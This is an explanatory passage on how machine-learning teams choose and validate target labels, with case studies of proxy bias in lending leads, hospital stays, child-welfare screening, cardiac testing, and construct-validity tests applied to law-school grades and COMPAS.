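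Passi and Barocas watched a target change over the course of a project. The company they studied owned a business they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people who want a car loan but have low credit scores or short credit histories, and sells these details, known as leads, to car dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

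Staff disagreed about what made a good lead. Some thought it depended on the applicant's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, and they decided to define quality by whether the dealer could finance the purchase. Because dealers had different approval rules, the model would have to match each applicant with a dealer likely to approve them. CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it which applicants they had approved. The data scientists advised the company to start collecting those decisions, and meanwhile both teams looked for something they could predict from the data they already had.

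The team had credit scores for about 10% of the leads. Knowing the score helped to predict who would get a loan, so the team planned to predict it for everyone else. But the scores came as ranges, and different suppliers used ranges that overlapped. Market research and word of mouth suggested that applicants with a score above 500 were much more likely to get approval. The team therefore reduced the target to whether a score was above or below 500, which made most of the overlaps irrelevant. However, many leads had a range of 476 to 525, so their scores could be on either side. For these leads, the models did little better than chance. Free tax data by zip code didn't help, and the team didn't buy better data because it couldn't tell beforehand whether the data would be useful. The project ended two months later.

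Each change made practical sense, but together they turned a question about what dealers wanted into one about credit scores. Afterwards, a business analyst blamed the failure on how hard it is to tell people with bad credit apart, which wasn't the problem CarCorp had set out to solve.

The changes would also have mattered to the applicants. Matching people with dealers would have given nearly everyone some chance of reaching one. With a cut-off at 500, people below it might never have reached a dealer, even if dealers had financed people like them before. But matching would have reproduced the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices, while the cut-off might have brought them applicants they wouldn't usually consider. Passi and Barocas leave open which is better, and the staff never explicitly debated the question. This was a single project, which Passi and Barocas chose because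 the changes were easy to see, but they report similar dynamics in several others.

### An experiment on choosing labels

The CarCorp teams considered only two main targets, dealers' decisions and credit scores, before the project stopped. Software that trains a model in seconds would let a team try many more candidates, but it might also lead people to focus too much on accuracy. In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) studied this with 48 students who had all taken at least a machine learning course or tutorial.

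The students imagined working for a university during the COVID-19 pandemic. One task was to find students with mental health problems who should be offered therapy, and the other was to find students whose academic performance had dropped and who needed tutoring. Each task came with ten yes-or-no survey answers. A label could be one answer or two joined by "or", which gives 10 + 45 = 55 candidates. For mental health, the answers ranged from frequent worry about one's mental health to frequent hand-washing. The software trained a model for any candidate and reported its sensitivity, the share of people with the label whom the model correctly identifies.

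Guo and colleagues compared four versions of the software. The Baseline version made no recommendations, so participants built candidates themselves and saw how well each model performed. Relevance First ranked the candidates by how closely they matched the goal, and Performance First ranked them by sensitivity. Pareto Front put a candidate at the top if every alternative that was better on one of these measures was worse on the other. Each participant did both tasks, using a different version for each, and 24 people used each version.

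People who used Baseline or Performance First chose labels that were easier to predict but less relevant. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. A positive number means the version named first had the higher average.

| Comparison | Sensitivity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Performance First against Relevance First | +0.84 | −1.33 |
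| Performance First against Pareto Front | +1.13 | −1.34 |
| Baseline against Relevance First | No effect size given | −1.14 |
| Baseline against Pareto Front | +0.84 | −1.16 |

These differences are large. One figure is missing, but a statistical model that accounted for each person doing two tasks found higher sensitivity with Baseline (p = 0.007). On average, Baseline users began with highly relevant labels and moved towards ones that were easier to predict, although the software didn't recommend them.

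The participants don't seem to have noticed. Whichever version they used, they rated their final choice as moderately relevant on average and said they had given relevance and performance similar importance. One participant described seeing that some labels had higher sensitivity, reconsidering them, and finding a reason they could be relevant after all.

The experiment has several limitations. Guo and colleagues selected the survey answers so that relevance and performance would conflict, but real data may not force a choice between them. For the academic task, they couldn't find suitable answers, so they reused the mental health data under new names and gave the most relevant name to the answer that was hardest to predict. Every version trained models quickly, so the experiment can't show that people would have drifted less with slower tools. The participants were students, and Guo and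 colleagues acknowledge that experts may have a firmer idea of what makes a label useful.

The relevance measure is also a problem. It came mainly from the similarity between text embeddings of the label's description and the goal's. Relevance First and Pareto Front showed users this same score, so those users were almost certain to do better on it.

Guo and colleagues therefore checked the score against human judgement. Four other students picked the more relevant label in each of 30 pairs per task. For mental health, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.44 between the students and the embeddings and 0.45 among the students. For academic performance, it averaged 0.64 between the students and the embeddings and 0.49 among the students. The experiment's participants made similar comparisons, and their agreement with the embeddings was 0.43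 for mental health and 0.53 for academic performance.

When Guo and colleagues rescored the final choices using the participants' own comparisons, the pattern was the same but weaker. Performance First still led to less relevant labels than Relevance First (g = 0.78, p = 0.036) and Pareto Front (g = 0.84, p = 0.018), but the gap between Baseline and Pareto Front was no longer significant (g = 0.75, p = 0.066). The evidence that people choose less relevant labels is therefore stronger when labels are ranked by performance than when people explore on their own.

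A simple precaution is to have people who understand the goal rank the candidates by relevance, in writing, before anyone sees an accuracy figure. Embedding similarity scores can't replace their judgment. Guo and colleagues note that these scores mainly pick up similar wording and may miss causal relationships. "Health care cost" and "health care need" share two of their three words, so they may score as similar even though cost and need can differ widely.

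## Tracing how each label is recorded

Once a team has a list of candidate labels, it should find out how each one gets into the data. The easiest way is to write a measurement model in words, working backwards from the record and listing every event that had to happen first. For each event, the team notes who had to act and whether two people with the same value of the construct could have different outcomes at that step.

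The table does this for health care cost, arrests and clicks, with the reasons people part ways after each semicolon.

| | Health care cost | Arrest | Click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | A patient has an illness that needs treatment | A person commits a crime | A post would be worth a user's time |
| Entry | The patient seeks care; some can't get time off work or reach a clinic | A victim reports the crime or an officer sees it; patrols and trust in the police vary | The platform shows the post to the user; its ranking system favours some posts |
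| Response | The patient receives care; doctors order more for some patients than for others | The police respond and identify a suspect; they put more effort into some cases | The user notices the post; those at the top of the screen get more attention |
| Record | The provider sends a bill; prices and billing codes vary | An officer makes an arrest; some suspects get a warning instead | The user clicks; a tempting headline helps |

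Small differences at several steps in a chain can compound into a large one. Suppose that in one neighbourhood the police learn of 60% of crimes, identify a suspect in half of those cases, and arrest half of the suspects. Then 15% of crimes lead to an arrest. If the police in another neighbourhood learn of 40% of crimes, identify a suspect in 40% of those cases, and also arrest half of the suspects, only 8% of crimes lead to an arrest. A person who commits a crime in the first neighbourhood is nearly twice as likely to have it on record, although the rates at any single step differ by a factor of at most 1.5.

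The team should also look for records created when the construct is absent. Police arrest innocent people, doctors bill for unnecessary scans, and users click by accident. A chain that starts from the construct will omit these cases, which is another reason to start from the record.

Here too, the people who do the work can help. A billing clerk, for example, will know which visits never produce a bill.

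### Five ways a label can go wrong

The chains so far run in one direction, from construct to label. Often, though, someone has already made decisions of the kind the model will inform, and those decisions affected what happened next. The causal framework of Guerdan and colleagues includes these decisions in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The features X influence the decision, and so does Z, the information available to the decision-maker but not to the model, such as a caller's tone of voice. The decision may then influence both the construct Y* and the label Y.

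A treatment can move patients' health needs and the cost of their care in opposite directions. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a programme that improves patients' health while raising the cost of their care. Someone who looked only at costs would conclude that these patients' health needs had grown.

They derive five sources of target variable bias from the diagram. The questions and tutoring examples below are one way to apply them.

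| Source | Question to ask | In the tutoring programme |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | Could two people who are alike on the construct get different labels? | A pupil with a private coach outscores one who has learned just as much |
| Intervention effects | Did earlier decisions change the outcome? | Last year's tutoring raised the results of the pupils who got it |
| Selective labels | Whose outcome is missing because of an earlier decision? | Nobody knows how the tutored pupils would have done without tutoring |
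| Selection bias | Did earlier decisions favour some kinds of people? | Schools gave most places to pupils with good attendance |
| Confounding | Did the people deciding know something that affects the outcome and isn't in the data? | Teachers picked pupils whose parents had promised to help with homework |

The last three are easy to confuse. If the district had chosen pupils for tutoring at random, it still wouldn't know how the tutored pupils would have done without help, but the other pupils' results would give a fair estimate. Once schools favour pupils with good attendance, the other pupils are no longer representative, but the district can use its attendance records to compare pupils with similar attendance. It has no record of what parents promised, so it can't adjust for that in the same way, and the usual statistical methods can't fully remove the bias.

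The purpose of the decision determines which outcome is missing. To select people by need, we need the outcome without help, Y(0), but to grant an opportunity, such as a loan or release before trial, we need the outcome if the person gets it. Liu and colleagues note that judges can release defendants unconditionally, set conditions such as supervision, or set bail. A defendant who appears in court after supervised release might not have done so without the supervision.

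Measurement error can affect any label, but the other four sources matter only when the decision can change the outcome. They don't matter for a model that estimates the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph, because no decision based on the estimate will change the food.

Researchers seldom study these problems when they test how people make decisions with a model's help. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 such experiments and found that 66 treated the label as the construct, assumed that the person and the model had the same information, and left out any effect of decisions on outcomes. These choices make the experiments simpler to run, but the results may not apply in a hospital or a court.

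### Length of stay

*Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from the University of Chicago's hospital, which wanted patients to go home as soon as they were ready. According to UChicago Medicine's *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal*, the hospital planned to identify the patients most likely to leave early and assign them case managers, who would remove anything that might delay them. The hospital's analysts first used clinical data, then found that adding the patient's zip code improved the model. They began in late 2017 with three years of records, and the zip code was one of the best predictors, according to a press report reposted by The Living Library.

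The chain helps to explain why an address might predict a hospital stay. A patient has to recover enough to leave, and then someone may have to arrange transport, help at home or a place in a nursing facility. So

length of stay = days until the patient is fit to leave + days spent waiting to leave

Addresses could be related to either part. People in some neighbourhoods may arrive sicker, and they may also wait longer because they have less help at home.

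Suppose two patients each need three days of treatment. One has family waiting with a car and leaves on the third day. The other lives alone and stays seven days, the last four spent waiting for a home carer. If the hospital used a model that correctly predicted both stays, it would send the case manager to the patient with the car, who needs no help. If people in poorer neighbourhoods face longer waits, the hospital would give most of its extra help to better-off patients, and adding zip codes to the model would make this worse by improving its predictions.

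Dropping the zip code would help only partly, because the label would still include the waiting days, and other features, such as the type of insurance, might predict them. It would be better to record the day doctors judge each patient fit to leave. The hospital could then predict the wait separately and send case managers to the patients with the longest expected waits. It would also need to trace how this date comes to be recorded, since a doctor who knows that no carer is available might put off declaring a patient fit.

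### Foster placement

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. According to Guerdan and colleagues, its developers wanted to assess the "latent risk" of maltreatment, meaning the risk before the county intervenes. Nobody can observe that risk directly, and one proxy label is whether the child later enters foster care.

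For a mistreated child to enter foster care, someone has to call the hotline, a worker has to decide to investigate the call, an investigator has to find grounds for concern, and the agency has to seek removal. After the call, the agency's own staff help determine the label. If they have been quicker to remove children from some families than from others in the same situation, a model trained to predict placement will reproduce that disparity as a difference in predicted risk.

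The label has two other problems from the framework. Placements are visible only for cases that hotline workers chose to investigate, so the data contain little information about the children in the cases they dismissed. An investigation may also lead to support that makes placement unnecessary. Suppose that 40 out of 100 families of a certain kind would lose their children without support, but only 10 would with it. A model trained on the records would estimate the risk at 10%, and a worker who trusted it might dismiss the next such family's case. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier work by Coston showing that ordinary prediction systematically underestimates risk in this way for the high-risk people who respond best to help.

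Alexandra Chouldechova and others who studied hotline screening proposed a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which asks what concerns would remain about using a model that predicted its label perfectly. A model that perfectly predicted foster placement would still give a low score to a mistreated child whom nobody ever reports, and a high score to a child whom the agency will remove by mistake.

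Child welfare agencies may have other outcomes on record, including repeat calls, confirmed allegations and hospital admissions. Admissions for injury are useful because the agency doesn't decide them, but they depend on whether an adult takes the child to hospital, and they leave out neglect that causes no injury.

### Heart attacks that nobody tested for

Missing labels can make a model's rankings worse than chance. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) reports that models ranked untested patients this poorly even though they ranked tested patients fairly well.

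The researchers studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that includes heart attacks and unstable angina. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, is cheap and quick. But confirming the diagnosis requires catheterisation, in which doctors thread a thin tube into the heart's arteries, and they do this only for patients they already suspect have the syndrome.

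The data came from the emergency department of a US hospital. In 2,437 visits the patient had a catheterisation within ten days, and in 65,854 the patient had neither a catheterisation nor a stress test. Schubert and colleagues fine-tuned three existing ECG models on the catheterised patients. The label was whether the patient got a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. Among catheterised patients, the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770.

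Untested patients have no such label, so Schubert and colleagues checked these patients' scores against major cardiovascular events in the following 30 days, reasoning that a missed heart attack often leads to one. The AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so patients with higher scores tended to be at lower risk.

#### How testing can reverse a ranking

Some forms of the disease show up on an ECG and others may not. Suppose a hidden form affects 5% of patients, whatever their ECG looks like, and causes symptoms that a doctor notices but that aren't in the model's input.

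Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs have the hidden disease. Doctors test 40 of those 50 (80%) because of their symptoms, but only 95 of the other 950 (10%). The disease is then present in 40 of the 135 tested patients, about 30%, and in 10 of the 865 untested patients, about 1%. Now suppose 5% of 1,000 patients with abnormal ECGs also have the disease, but doctors test 90% of this group regardless of symptoms. The disease rate is then 5% among both the tested and the untested.

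The disease also has a visible form. Suppose that, among patients without the hidden form, the visible form affects 2% of those with normal ECGs and 20% of those with abnormal ones. The total risks are then as follows.

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients | 31% | 24% |
| Untested patients | 3% | 24% |

A model trained on the tested patients will correctly learn that, among them, those with normal ECGs are at higher risk. If it is then used to rank untested patients by risk, it will put nearly everyone in the wrong order. Statisticians call this collider bias. The ECG and the hidden disease are unrelated in the whole population, but they become related among tested patients because both affect who gets tested.

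Schubert and colleagues simulated the same process with 70% of disease cases hidden. As testing went from random to fully dependent on the ECG and symptoms, the AUC among untested patients fell below 0.5, ending at 0.38. With fully targeted testing, the ranking reversed once roughly 35–40% of cases were hidden. Reweighting the tested patients to resemble the untested ones helped only if the weights accounted for symptoms.

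#### A narrower label

If hidden cases cause the reversal, a label without them should avoid it. Schubert and colleagues tried this with data from 18,909 patients in Chongqing, China, all of whom had their arteries examined. They trained a separate model for each form of the disease and applied the models to the US patients. The table gives the AUC for cardiovascular events within 30 days.

| Training label | Catheterised patients | Untested patients |
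|---|---|---|
| Heart attack from an acutely blocked artery | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with a characteristic ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.402 | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.573 | 0.517 |

Unstable angina can occur with a normal ECG. Among untested patients, 34.3% of those in the lowest tenth of scores from the unstable angina model had a cardiovascular event, compared with 5.7% of those in the highest tenth. The model trained on the broad label was almost useless for these patients, even though that label seems the most complete.

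The unstable angina result may have another cause, because that model also ranked catheterised patients the wrong way round. About 15% of the Chongqing recordings came from people with heart attacks, whose ECGs often look abnormal. A model that has to pick out unstable angina among these recordings could learn to give abnormal ECGs a low score, even if testing had no effect.

This explanation doesn't fit the three models trained on stents and bypasses, since doctors also use those procedures for heart attacks. But for those models, the outcome changed from a procedure to a cardiovascular event when the patients changed, and an untested patient can have an event for reasons unrelated to a missed diagnosis. So although the theory predicts the reversal, we can't tell from the study how much of it came from selective testing.

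Before choosing a diagnosis as a label, a team should ask doctors what leads them to order the test for it, and whether the model's features could reveal the disease. The team should also find an outcome that is recorded for untested patients. A hospital that chooses a narrower label will need another way to find patients with unstable angina, such as by their symptoms and blood tests.

### Labels that come from human judgement

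For some labels, the last event in the chain is a person looking at something and choosing a category. Radiologists grade x-rays, and moderators mark comments as toxic. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a measurement model for this work:

judgement = true value + difficulty of the item + habits of the annotator + noise on the day

When the answer is a category, the sum determines how likely the annotator is to choose the right one. In one of their illustrations, annotators check factual claims. The claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression is false, but it is a difficult item because anyone might answer "unverifiable". An annotator who knows little medicine may get a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures wrong every time. And an annotator may know that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, but still give the wrong answer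 when tired.

The usual remedy is to collect several judgements and take the majority. This reduces noise and, if the annotators are a varied group, the effect of individual habits. It doesn't correct errors that all the annotators make. If radiologists all miss the same causes of knee pain, they'll agree, and their agreement will look like evidence that the labels are good.

Some tasks may not have a single true value. One annotator may always find "You're being ridiculous" offensive, while another never does. Chew and colleagues allow for this by adding a term for each annotator's own interpretation of each item. Whether to average over these differences depends on what the label is meant to measure. A platform that enforces one rule for everyone needs a shared answer, but a platform that hides comments a particular reader would find offensive needs to know who gave which answer.

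To find out which description suits a task, Chew and colleagues analysed a dataset in which four annotators judged 500 pairs of sentences. The annotators said whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, and explained why. Two months later they reviewed all the answers and explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them.

Whether errors varied more between items or between annotators depended on what counted as the truth. When Chew and colleagues used the consensus answer, errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale) than between annotators (0.30). When they counted an answer as wrong only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, errors varied greatly between annotators (1.19) and hardly at all between items (0.05). Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's answers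 more readily than other pairs did. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a shared one.

That conclusion seems too strong for four annotators. A standard deviation estimated from four people is very uncertain, and someone who rejects many of their own earlier answers may just be a strict reviewer. In the analysis of who accepted whose answers, items varied almost as much (0.97) as reviewers did (1.08). Chew and colleagues also point out that two people may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

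Their method is still useful for planning. If a team has several people label the same items, has them relabel some items after a few weeks, and records who gave each answer, it can estimate how much of the disagreement comes from hard items, from differences between annotators, and from the same annotator answering differently on different days. These estimates require the individual answers, so a team can't make them if it keeps only the majority answer.

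## Questions and statistical tests of construct validity

Tracing how a label comes to be recorded shows where it could go wrong, but finding out whether it does takes evidence. Jacobs and Wallach list eight kinds to look for: reliability and seven aspects of construct validity.

Suppose a law school wants to admit applicants with academic promise. It plans to train a model on its past students to predict whether an applicant's first-year grades would be above the median. The table applies the eight questions to that label, with examples of evidence the school could collect before using the model.

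| Aspect | Question about first-year grades | Evidence | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Would the same student get the same label again? | Re-mark some exams; compare autumn and spring grades | Many students move from one side of the median to the other |
| Face validity | Do the labels look plausible? | Professors read a list of students with high and low grades | Students whom every professor admires are below the median |
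| Content validity | Do grades cover what the school means by promise, and nothing else? | Compare a written definition of promise with the exam papers | The definition includes research, which no exam covers |
| Convergent validity | Do grades agree with other credible measures of promise? | Correlate grades with supervisors' ratings of casework | There is little or no correlation |
| Discriminant validity | Do grades reflect something they shouldn't? | Correlate grades with typing speed | Fast typists do much better |
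| Predictive validity | Do grades predict related outcomes that played no part in the label? | Look up which past students later passed the bar exam | Students with high grades pass no more often |
| Hypothesis validity | Do grades fit what people already know about promise? | Check whether students with high grades gain more from advanced courses | They gain no more than other students |
| Consequential validity | What will happen if the school selects people this way? | Rerun past admissions with the model; ask staff and applicants | Undergraduates start to avoid hard courses |

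### Using the list

A reliable measurement gives the same result when repeated, as long as the construct hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a failure in Universal Credit, a UK welfare benefit. The system added up a claimant's wages over one-month periods that started on the date the person applied. Someone who earned £1,000 a month, paid on 30 March and 29 April, could appear to have earned £2,000 in one month and receive less benefit as a result. The developers could have found the fault by moving the start date and checking whether the income figure changed. A different result isn't always a fault, because the construct itself may have changed, as when a student's grades rise between autumn and spring because the student has learned how to study law.

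Most labels look plausible, including harmful ones, so passing the face validity check is weak evidence that a label is valid. Jacobs and Wallach treat face validity as a prerequisite that must be supplemented with other evidence.

Content validity is harder to judge when people disagree about the construct. Some professors may think of promise as quick reasoning, and others as the patience to work through a long case. Jacobs and Wallach don't require them to agree, but the school should say which meaning it has chosen. It should also check how the label combines its parts. If the school averages exam marks, it assumes that a strong paper in contract law makes up for a weak one in criminal law.

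A team can answer some of these questions from documents alone. Wang, Landers and colleagues wrote eleven questions for health care models in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022). One is whether the label is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs, and another is whether it was measured similarly across groups. They applied the checklist to four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They concluded that readmission measures the use of health care rather than the need for it, because it also depends on insurance, access and willingness to seek care. None of the validation studies they found compared the models' performance for Black and white patients.

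A test of convergent validity depends on the quality of the measure used for comparison. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, got a low score from a model of teacher effectiveness despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents. That disagreement is a reason to doubt the model, since the reviewers had seen her teach. Agreement between measures can also be misleading. For example, first-year and second-year grades will probably correlate well because students sit similar exams in both years. Jacobs and Wallach warn that risk scores built on arrests would probably agree with one another, hiding their shared flaw.

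To test discriminant validity, the team needs to decide what correlation it expects before calculating it, because the right correlation isn't always zero. Socioeconomic status is related to race in the United States, so a measure of it that had no correlation with race would be suspect, as would one that correlated perfectly with gender.

Testing predictive validity requires outcomes that played no part in the label, so accuracy on held-back cases is not enough. Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that predictive validity overlaps with hypothesis validity, and some researchers merge the two. In both, exceptions can be more useful than the overall pattern. For example, people with low incomes tend to have worse health, but students from wealthy families often have low incomes and good health. Investigating that exception would show that income leaves out wealth.

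Consequential validity is different because even an accurate measurement can lack it. A kitchen designer who sets worktop height by people's standing height may measure everyone correctly and still build a kitchen that a wheelchair user can't use.

Jacobs and Wallach give no thresholds for passing these tests, so a team can explain away any result it dislikes. Writing down in advance what would count as a failure makes that harder.

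### Separating the quality from the method of measuring it

The Law School Admission Test (LSAT) is timed, and so are many first-year law exams. If LSAT scores correlate with first-year grades, a school with only these two measures can't tell whether that is because both reflect academic promise or because both reward people who work well under time pressure.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats every test as a "trait-method unit", whose scores depend partly on the quality of interest (the trait) and partly on how it is measured (the method). To separate the two, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates all the resulting scores with one another.

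Suppose the law school defines promise as legal reasoning and doesn't want to select people for their memory. It measures each ability both by timed exams and by ratings from supervisors who watch students handle real cases. The correlations in this example are invented.

| | Reasoning, by exam | Memory, by exam | Reasoning, by supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, by exam | 0.60 | | |
| Reasoning, by supervisor | 0.40 | 0.20 | |
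| Memory, by supervisor | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

Campbell and Fiske make four checks:

1. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should clearly correlate. Here they do, at 0.40 for both traits.
2. That correlation should be higher than the one between different traits measured by different methods. It is, since 0.40 is more than 0.20.
3. It should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. It isn't, since 0.40 is less than 0.60 and 0.65.
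4. With three or more traits, the pattern of correlations among them should be similar whichever method the researcher uses.

The exams measure reasoning to some extent, but students' exam marks for reasoning correlate more strongly with their exam marks for memory than with their supervisors' ratings of their reasoning. A model trained on these marks would partly select people who are good at exams.

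Measures often fail tests of construct validity because two traits measured by the same method correlate more strongly than one trait measured by two methods. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy and honesty, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74. But the honesty ratings correlated at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. Children who liked a classmate may have rated that classmate highly on everything.

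A test can also fail because it correlates too strongly with a test of something else. Campbell and Fiske's example is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its parts, on memory, comprehension and vocabulary, correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31 and with the matching parts of a test of general mental alertness at 0.31 to 0.48. The data gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate quality.

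The two methods should be as independent as possible. If supervisors see students' exam marks before rating them, agreement between the ratings and the marks is much weaker evidence. The school also has grades only for people it admitted. If it admitted only applicants with high LSAT scores, their scores will vary less than those of all applicants, and the correlation between LSAT scores and grades will usually be lower than if the school had admitted everyone who applied.

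Campbell and Fiske consider agreement between two clearly different methods a satisfactory minimum for convergent validity. Discriminant validity has no such minimum, because a researcher can show that a measure differs from, for example, measures of memory and typing speed, but can never rule out every other quality it might reflect.

Their checks compare raw correlations, which measurement error lowers, and don't test whether a difference could be due to chance. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, address both problems by measuring each combination of trait and method with several questions, estimating the correlations without the error, and testing the differences statistically. This suits large surveys, such as their example, a study of 18,047 students. A law school worried that its model selects applicants by race or gender usually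 can't use this method, because it has only one record each of an applicant's race and gender.

### A test with only one measure of the unwanted outcome

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test that needs only one such record. It compares how well a score predicts two kinds of yes-or-no outcome. Permissible proxies are reasonable stand-ins for the construct, such as grades or passing the bar exam. Impermissible proxies are outcomes that would be wrong to use as targets, such as race. A valid score may still predict race to some extent, because unequal schooling can affect the promise that the score is meant to measure. Coston therefore requires only that the score predict the permissible proxies better than the impermissible ones.

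The test has four steps.

1. Recalibrate the score separately for each outcome. A 60% chance of above-median grades isn't a 60% chance of being white, so the analyst uses held-out cases to turn the score into a probability of each outcome. The formula is 1/(1 + exp(A × score + B)), and each outcome gets its own A and B.
2. Calculate the loss, or size of the error, for each person and outcome in a further set of cases. Coston mainly uses log loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability that the recalibrated score gave to what actually happened. A prediction of 90% has a loss of 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong.
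3. Compare the losses. If there is one permissible proxy, the analyst subtracts its loss from the impermissible proxy's loss for each person, and uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the differences tend to be positive. If there are several, the analyst ranks the losses within each person, from lowest to highest, and averages the impermissible proxy's rank. With three permissible proxies, the average would be 2.5 if the score predicted all four outcomes equally well. The p-value comes from shuffling each person's losses many times and counting how often the average rank is at least as high as the real one.
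4. Correct for the number of tests. Under Holm's method, with four tests and an overall limit of 0.05, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.05/4, the next no more than 0.05/3, and so on. Once one fails, all the larger ones fail too.

The null hypothesis is that the score predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well. A low p-value is evidence against this, so the score passes. Coston calls a failure inconclusive because a sound score can fail when there are too few cases.

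#### Law school results

Coston used data from the Law School Admission Council to train a model that predicts above-median first-year grades from LSAT scores and undergraduate grades. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, cumulative grades and passing the bar.

The model passed the test for gender, which was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of people and the best predicted for 2.4%. It failed the test for race, recorded as white or non-white, which was the best predicted for 91% and the worst predicted for 5%.

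Coston also tried adversarial training, which trains a second model to predict race from the first model's internal representation and penalises the first model when those predictions are accurate. The table gives the AUC of both versions for each outcome.

| Outcome | Standard model | Trained to hide race |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Cumulative grades | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Passing the bar | 0.76 | 0.65 |
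| Race | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Adversarial training removed much of the information about race, but the second version also failed the test for race, again with a p-value of almost 1. This version's score correlated less with race than with any permissible proxy, so Coston takes the failure as a sign that correlations can be falsely reassuring. The failure could also mean that something other than information about race is causing the result.

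#### The effect of a 93% white sample

In these data, 93% of people are white. After recalibration, a score that contained no information about anyone would give everybody a 93% chance of being white and about a 50% chance of above-median grades. For a white person, the log loss would be 0.07 for race and 0.69 for grades. Such a score would predict race better than grades for 93% of people, so the finding that race was best predicted for 91% is weak evidence that the real score captures race.

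The problem appears in one of Coston's additional analyses, which used high family income, true of about 8% of people, as the impermissible proxy. The model could barely predict family income, with an AUC of 0.54, compared with 0.65 for cumulative grades. But after recalibration, the model's loss was lower for family income than for grades for 92% of people, and it failed the test.

Coston recalibrates so that differences in how common the outcomes are don't distort the comparison. This step matters because both versions of the model pass the test for race without it. A raw score near 50% is a poor prediction of an outcome that is true of 93% of people, so the model appears to contain little information about race. Recalibration corrects this but then makes the model appear to contain a lot of information about race, because a low average loss is easy to get on an outcome that is nearly always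 the same.

One solution would be to measure how much the score improves on a useless score that gives everyone the average probability. Coston compares race with grades alone and reports that the average log loss was 0.50 lower for race. The useless score would produce a gap of about 0.44 by itself. The remaining 0.06 or so suggests that the real score contains more information about race than about grades, though the difference is much smaller than the 0.50 gap implies.

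The AUCs support the same conclusion, and they don't depend on how common an outcome is. But the 0.89 figure is based on comparisons with the 7% of people who aren't white, and Coston notes that data processing removed some observations, particularly among non-white applicants. Those who remain may not be typical.

Even a reliable AUC of 0.89 wouldn't show that the model mainly measures race. First-year grades depend on luck, course choice and which law school a student attends, so a perfect measure of promise might predict them poorly. If promise also differed between racial groups because of unequal schooling, the same measure could predict race better than it predicted grades. The test works only if the permissible proxies are good enough, which the analyst has to establish by other means.

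#### COMPAS and the choice of impermissible outcome

Coston's second example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts and the subject of a long dispute about racial fairness. Using data from Broward County, Florida, she tested whether the score predicts re-arrest within two years better than it predicts whether a defendant is under 25 or whether a defendant is Black. The AUCs were close, at 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race.

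COMPAS failed the test for age, with a p-value of almost 1. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the threshold of 0.025 that applied because Coston ran two tests. If she had tested race alone, the threshold would have been 0.05 and COMPAS would have passed. The race result is too close to the threshold to be treated as conclusive.

The age result is harder to interpret than the p-value suggests. Defendants under 25 are a minority even in the highest-scoring tenth, where they make up a third, so the score has the same advantage in predicting age that the law school model had in predicting race. The result also depends on the age cut-off Coston chose. Moving it to 20 would make the outcome rarer and the test harder to pass, without changing the score.

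Age is also an awkward choice of impermissible proxy. Nobody wants a law school to predict race, but younger defendants are re-arrested more often, so a score that uses that fact will also predict age. Coston explains that she is asking whether the score detects any risk beyond age, not objecting to the use of age. A more direct test would compare defendants of the same age to see whether those with higher scores are re-arrested more often.

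#### What a pass is worth

Passing the test doesn't make the label a good one. Coston points out that re-arrest may be a poor measure of crime even if a score predicts it better than it predicts race. In the hypothetical health system that spends less on group B, the full model predicts high spending without error but doesn't always predict a patient's group correctly, so it would pass with group as the impermissible proxy. Using that model, the system would still turn away patients in B who are sicker than some it admits from A.

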